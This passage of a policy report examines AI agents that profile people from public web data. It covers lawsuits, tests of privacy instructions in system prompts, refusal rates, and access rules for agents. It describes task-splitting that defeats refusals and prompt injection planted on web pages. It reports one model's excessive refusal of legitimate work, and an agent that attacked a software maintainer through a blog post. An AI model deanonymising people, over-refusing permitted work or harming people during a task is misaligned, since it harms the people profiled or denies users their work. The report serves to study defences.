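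The amendment suggests that both parties could accept treating the analysis of purchased data as a form of surveillance, but it is unclear how much it prevents. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* warns that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could severely weaken it. EFF makes a similar criticism, because agencies often rely on data about Americans that they gathered incidentally. For example, an analyst searching a purchased database for foreign suspects could end up with profiles of many Americans without intending to watch any of them.

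### The lawsuits and Congress

When Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts under different laws and got opposite results.

On 27 August 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model, and the government's case rested mainly on a loss of trust.

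On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a designation under a separate procurement law, with one of the three judges dissenting. The majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to rehear it, writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

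These cases concern retaliation, fair process and the government's power to exclude a supplier, so even a final ruling for either side would not decide whether agencies may use AI to build profiles from purchased data.

Congress could decide that but has not. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped federal agencies from buying certain data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. It passed the House in 2024, but the Senate never took it up. In *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, Scott (2026) backs two newer bills that would also close the gap. One of them, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was still pending in July 2026 and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

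## Tests of safeguards and of narrower access rules

Developers, websites and companies that run agents can limit profiling without waiting for Congress. They have many proposals to choose from, but researchers have tested only a few, and most of the tests concern instructions to the model.

### Telling a model not to identify people

Ko and colleagues repeated their InferLink test, in which agents often matched an anonymous record to a named person, and changed only the system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model). They added a privacy instruction telling the agent not to link records through details that the two files shared, to refuse requests to find a particular person in the anonymous file, and to offer group statistics instead. They also scored how well the agent completed its task, with a maximum score of 1.

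| Request | Model | Share identified, before and after | Useful work, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks for an identity | Claude 4.5 | 77% → 7% | 0.97 → 0.92 |
| | GPT-5 | 13% → 0% | 0.87 → 0.77 |
| | o4-mini | 40% → 5% | 0.82 → 0.75 |
| User asks who is in both tables | Claude 4.5 | 92% → 7% | 0.98 → 0.82 |
| | GPT-5 | 85% → 0% | 0.85 → 0.79 |
| | o4-mini | 48% → 7% | 0.73 → 0.63 |
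| User asks for a particular person | Claude 4.5 | 98% → 3% | 0.99 → 0.45 |
| | GPT-5 | 85% → 2% | 0.87 → 0.82 |
| | o4-mini | 72% → 20% | 0.77 → 0.60 |

The first three rows give the best estimate of how much of the score an honest user would lose, between 0.05 and 0.10. Claude 4.5 lost far more when the user asked for a particular person. Ko and colleagues attribute this to excessive refusal, though some of the loss may come from the instruction preventing identification, as intended. GPT-5 gave almost the same protection with a tenth of the loss, so a large loss isn't inevitable.

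The instruction was easier to apply in one respect than it would be on the web, because it told the agent to expect one file of identified people and one of anonymous people. Web pages don't come with such labels. The operator also writes the system prompt, so a company can add the instruction to avoid unmasking its customers by accident, or leave it out if it wants to unmask them.

*Profiling for Pennies* tested a similar defence against a tool built for profiling. The researchers instructed four models to refuse privacy-related tasks, then gave them requests from four stages of the tool's work. Three models blocked nothing at any stage. GPT-4o blocked 6.9% of 510 requests at the stage where the tool draws conclusions, and nothing at the other three. The researchers counted generously, treating any answer the tool couldn't parse as blocked.

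Splitting a task into innocent parts weakens refusal because each part, such as summarising a page, looks like something an honest user might want, and the model never receives the whole request. The InferLink agents, by contrast, had both files and the full conversation. The two studies also used mostly different models, so splitting the task may not explain the whole difference in their results.

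### How often agents refused

Agents rarely refused without special instructions. In InferLink, they declined 19 of 360 explicit requests to identify someone (5%), and none of the requests where identification was only a by-product. GPT-5 refused most often, in 5 of 20 cases, when the user named a target and the clues were places and times. Ko and colleagues suspect that this combination looked more like tracking someone. o4-mini identified fewer people than the other models mainly because it was worse at matching records, so its lower numbers don't show that it was more cautious.

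The other studies suggest the same conclusion, but their results are harder to interpret. When Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists from their interviews, the agent gave no name for 22. The published figure counts refusals together with cases where the agent found no convincing match, so the refusal rate could be anything from zero to 67%. In *Profiling for Pennies*, most of the ordinary models that could search the web never refused to produce a profile, and the profiling tool encountered no refusals when it investigated the 30 volunteers.

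A developer could instead watch for suspicious patterns across many requests. Lermen and colleagues suggest this but are pessimistic, because their own method consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which are all common legitimate tasks. 爱范儿 reports that Paleka and colleagues want developers to treat intrusive investigations of ordinary people as a priority for misuse prevention, and to test how well a model can conduct them before releasing it, as they already do for cyberattacks. Such tests would show whether a safeguard worked on the newest models, but would not themselves be a safeguard.

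### What developers' policies say about public facts

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, directly contradicts the public-availability rule. To protect people's privacy, it instructs models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about them, even if the information is available somewhere online. It also discourages models from helping to collect or combine such information without a legitimate reason, but allows ordinary work with public documents and facts about public figures.

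OpenAI has since replaced that version. Its October 2026 announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, so the approach to public personal data is probably much the same.

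Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, relies more on weighing considerations. It lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should consider. Claude should also consider how much its help would add to what is freely available, which is the argument from marginal risk.

Suppose a user asks for a nurse's home address, which a people-search site sells for a dollar. Under OpenAI's approach, the address being on sale is no reason to give it out. Under Anthropic's, it is a reason, but the nurse's privacy may outweigh it. The practical difference may be small, since both ChatGPT and Claude declined such requests when journalists tried them. It could matter more for less obviously sensitive facts, such as which gym the nurse uses.

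### Changing what is on the page

If agents rarely refuse, the people and websites that publish information could try to make it less useful for profiling.

One safeguard is to have a language model remove identifying details from text. Lermen and colleagues unintentionally tested a weak version of this on Hacker News profiles, and an agent still identified two-thirds of the users. A stricter edit that also removed broader clues should protect people better.

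Lermen and colleagues also cite work by Staab and colleagues on a more thorough method, in which one model tries to infer personal details from a text and another rewrites the passages that gave them away. The rewritten text can remain useful to readers. Other researchers they cite found that context can still reveal sensitive attributes even after commercial software has removed the explicit identifiers. In the most encouraging result, models that could identify many people from Wikipedia text struggled with anonymised court rulings, perhaps because little else on the web describes the same events.

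Stronger editing would make forums much less useful to their users. A post asking whether to leave a night job on a particular hospital's stroke ward gets better advice than one asking whether to leave "a job in healthcare".

*Profiling for Pennies* also tested whether people could defend their own pages with prompt injection, by planting text on them. Some of the text was an instruction for any visiting model to abandon its task, and some was false information about the page's owner. Neither method had a success rate above 0.23%, and combining them blocked nothing. Attackers who adapt their wording to a particular model may do much better, so the result doesn't show that these models resist prompt injection in general.

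The remaining proposals for publishers are untested. One is to remove metadata, the hidden details that a camera or program saves in a file. *Profiling for Pennies* reports that 15 of the 49 PDFs the tool collected exposed the author and the software used, and 7 of 49 images still had details such as the camera model, creator or location. Most of the files therefore exposed little of this kind even without removal. Removing metadata would help the few people whose photographs reveal where they live, but it would also remove the photographer's credit and evidence that investigators use to check where a picture came from.

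Websites could also stop linking a person's accounts automatically, or print only initials when announcing prizewinners. Links probably matter more than metadata, because they let an agent go from a homepage to a hobby account without guessing. However, a programmer who links a CV to a code repository usually wants employers to follow the link, and a student who wins a prize may want their full name published.

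Rate limits restrict how many pages a visitor can open in a given time. Lermen and colleagues recommend them, along with detecting automated copying and restricting bulk downloads, but tested none of these measures. At 1,000 pages a day, copying one page for each of the 89,000 Hacker News accounts in their matching experiment would take 89 days. But the profiles of the 30 volunteers in *Profiling for Pennies* contained an average of nine web addresses each. Even if the tool opened ten times as many pages to find them, the same limit would allow it to profile 11 people a day, and more if the pages were on several sites. Rate limits can therefore obstruct bulk matching while barely affecting someone who wants to profile one person. They also obstruct research that requires many pages, such as a sociologist's study of five years of a forum's discussions.

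Under the public-availability rule, a website can exclude agents from a page by requiring visitors to log in, because the page is then no longer public. Nobody has to judge the page's contents. But an agent can still get in with its owner's account, and the login wall may shut out casual readers, search engines and web archives.

### Rules that depend on what the agent has read

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) models a kind of rule that financial firms used to prevent conflicts of interest. Unlike an item-by-item check, the rule takes account of what someone has already read.

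Suppose a consultancy advises two rival banks and an oil company. A new consultant may open any client's files. Once she has read Bank A's, she can still open those and the oil company's, but not Bank B's. A colleague who started with Bank B can't open Bank A's, so whether a bank's files are off limits depends on what the consultant has already read.

The same idea can apply to web pages. An agent is given a list of forbidden combinations of information, and it may open a page only if that page and everything it has already read together contain none of them. If the list includes "a private person's home address and working hours", an agent that has read a swimming instructor's timetable may not open a page with her address, or the reverse.

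This repairs the first premise in principle, but it is hard to apply to the open web:

- Somebody has to write F, and the Netflix attack showed that nobody can foresee every dangerous combination.
- The check has to know what is on a page before the agent does, so a separate program must read it first.
- The history leaves out what the user and the model already know, and a user can get round it by splitting the facts between sessions or agents.

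Brewer and Nash's model also restricts writing, because a consultant who had read two clients' files could copy one client's secrets into the other's. Applied strictly, the rule bars anyone who has read confidential files from two companies from writing to either company's files. It exempts information disguised so that readers can't tell which company it describes. Research agents are meant to combine sources in a report, so the full rule would prevent most of their work.

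A milder version, which InferLink tested as a privacy instruction, lets an agent read both items but forbids it from combining them. The results are encouraging for agents with honest operators, but they come from tests that used only pairs of ten-row tables and a single forbidden combination.

### Limits on purpose, number and time

A purpose limit restricts an agent to information that serves the user's stated purpose. An agent checking a plumber's qualifications could open a trade register but not the plumber's wedding photographs. This is close to Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, and it does not require a list of every dangerous combination. Its weakness is that users can lie about their purpose; a stalker, for example, can claim to be organising a school reunion.

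A limit on how many people each account can look up doesn't depend on the user's honesty. In the imaginary city, cheap agents made 200,000 people worth investigating. If each account could investigate 20 people a month, an organisation would need 10,000 accounts to investigate them all in that time. The limit wouldn't protect a woman whose former partner wants only her address. Refusals in popular products mainly deter people like him, who have one target and won't set up an agent of their own, so the two measures work better together. The limit would also hinder a reporter tracing 300 victims of a disaster, and the developer would have to turn the reporter away or find a way to verify the reason for the search.

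Retention limits set how long an agent may keep what it finds. In the swimming pool example, 84 saved pages showed when an instructor would be out every Thursday. If the agent had to delete each page after seven days, it would never hold more than one week's timetable and could not tell a routine from a single shift. It would also have to delete the home addresses that the manager had posted by mistake. The limit would hinder users who need a long record, such as a tenant documenting how often a landlord changes the advertised rent. Applying it only to information about private individuals would avoid this problem for many of them, but the agent would have to identify that information.

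### Limits on what an agent may do

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* restricts combinations of abilities. It lists three:

- processing untrustworthy input, such as web pages
- accessing sensitive systems or private data
- changing things or communicating with the outside world

An agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these in any session. If a task needs all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the developer should have another reliable way to validate them. The furniture maker's price researcher can read the web and send requests to websites because it has no access to the company's contracts.

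Willison objected that Meta's original diagram labelled each pair of abilities "safe", because an agent that reads untrustworthy pages and can act on the world may do harm even without private data. A member of Meta's team replied that the second ability covers access to any system that matters, not only to private data, so an agent without it should be able to act only in places such as a sealed test environment. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

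The reply narrows the disagreement, but it makes the rule stricter than it first appears. An agent attacked a matplotlib maintainer just by publishing on a blog that anyone can read, which may not seem like a sensitive system. Meta's rule is also meant to protect the agent's user from prompt injection. It does not address a dossier that the user asked for, because an agent can write one from public pages alone and hand it over.

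Some deployed products already limit agents' actions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes controls for its always-on agents, which work across a user's connected apps. Users can set rules for what an agent may do, and a separate check runs before the agent acts. This check can stop an unwanted email or purchase, but it happens after the agent has done its reading.

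### A recruitment agent under six rules

An engineering firm wants to hire a bridge inspector and has 200 applicants. It gives an agent their CVs and access to the open web. One applicant, Maria, appears on five public pages:

- a register of qualified engineers
- a conference programme that lists her talk on corrosion
- a running club's results
- her sister's fundraising page, which mentions Maria's kidney disease
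- a pseudonymous blog that criticises an unnamed employer's safety record

Under the public-availability rule, the agent may open all five. It may work out from the conference programme and the blog that Maria is the blogger, notice that her race results stopped when her illness began, and put everything in a report. It may do the same for the other 199 applicants and keep the reports indefinitely. The rule covers only access, so it doesn't address whether the agent may email the rejections.

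The table shows what five narrower rules would allow instead. The specific limits are invented.

| Rule | What it permits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: only evidence of fitness for the job | The register and the conference programme | The agent may miss a local news story about faked inspections if nobody listed newspapers as relevant |
| Combination: no unmasking of pseudonyms and no inferences about health | Reading any page, but not naming the blogger or reporting the illness | The firm may fail to discover that an applicant has been boasting anonymously about cutting corners |
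| Volume: finalists only | Searches on 10 people | False claims in the other 190 CVs go unchecked, and may push an honest applicant off the shortlist |
| Retention: delete after six months | Using the reports until the firm has made its choice | An applicant who later alleges discrimination may find that the evidence has gone |
| Action: the agent can only write reports | Recommendations, with a person making every decision and contacting applicants | Staff time |

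The volume and action rules support each other. If a manager needs 20 minutes to read a report and check its main claims, ten reports take 3 hours and 20 minutes, while 200 take about 67 hours. A firm that investigated everyone would be tempted to approve the agent's recommendations without reading them. At $16 a search, the volume rule would also cut the bill from $3,200 to $160.

If Maria becomes a finalist, however, three of the five rules do little to keep her illness out of the decision. The volume rule allows the search, the retention rule deletes the report only after the firm has used it, and the action rule means a manager reads about her kidney illness before deciding. The purpose and combination rules protect her but are the hardest to enforce. Ordinary software can count searches, delete files and block outgoing email, but deciding whether a page is relevant to inspecting bridges,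 or whether two facts together imply an illness, requires judgement. In practice, that means relying on a model to follow instructions.

InferLink suggests that models can often follow such instructions when the operator is honest. A manager determined to learn about Maria's health could still search for her by hand, as managers could before agents existed. But a firm that asked an agent only to check her qualifications would be much less likely to also receive a diagnosis.
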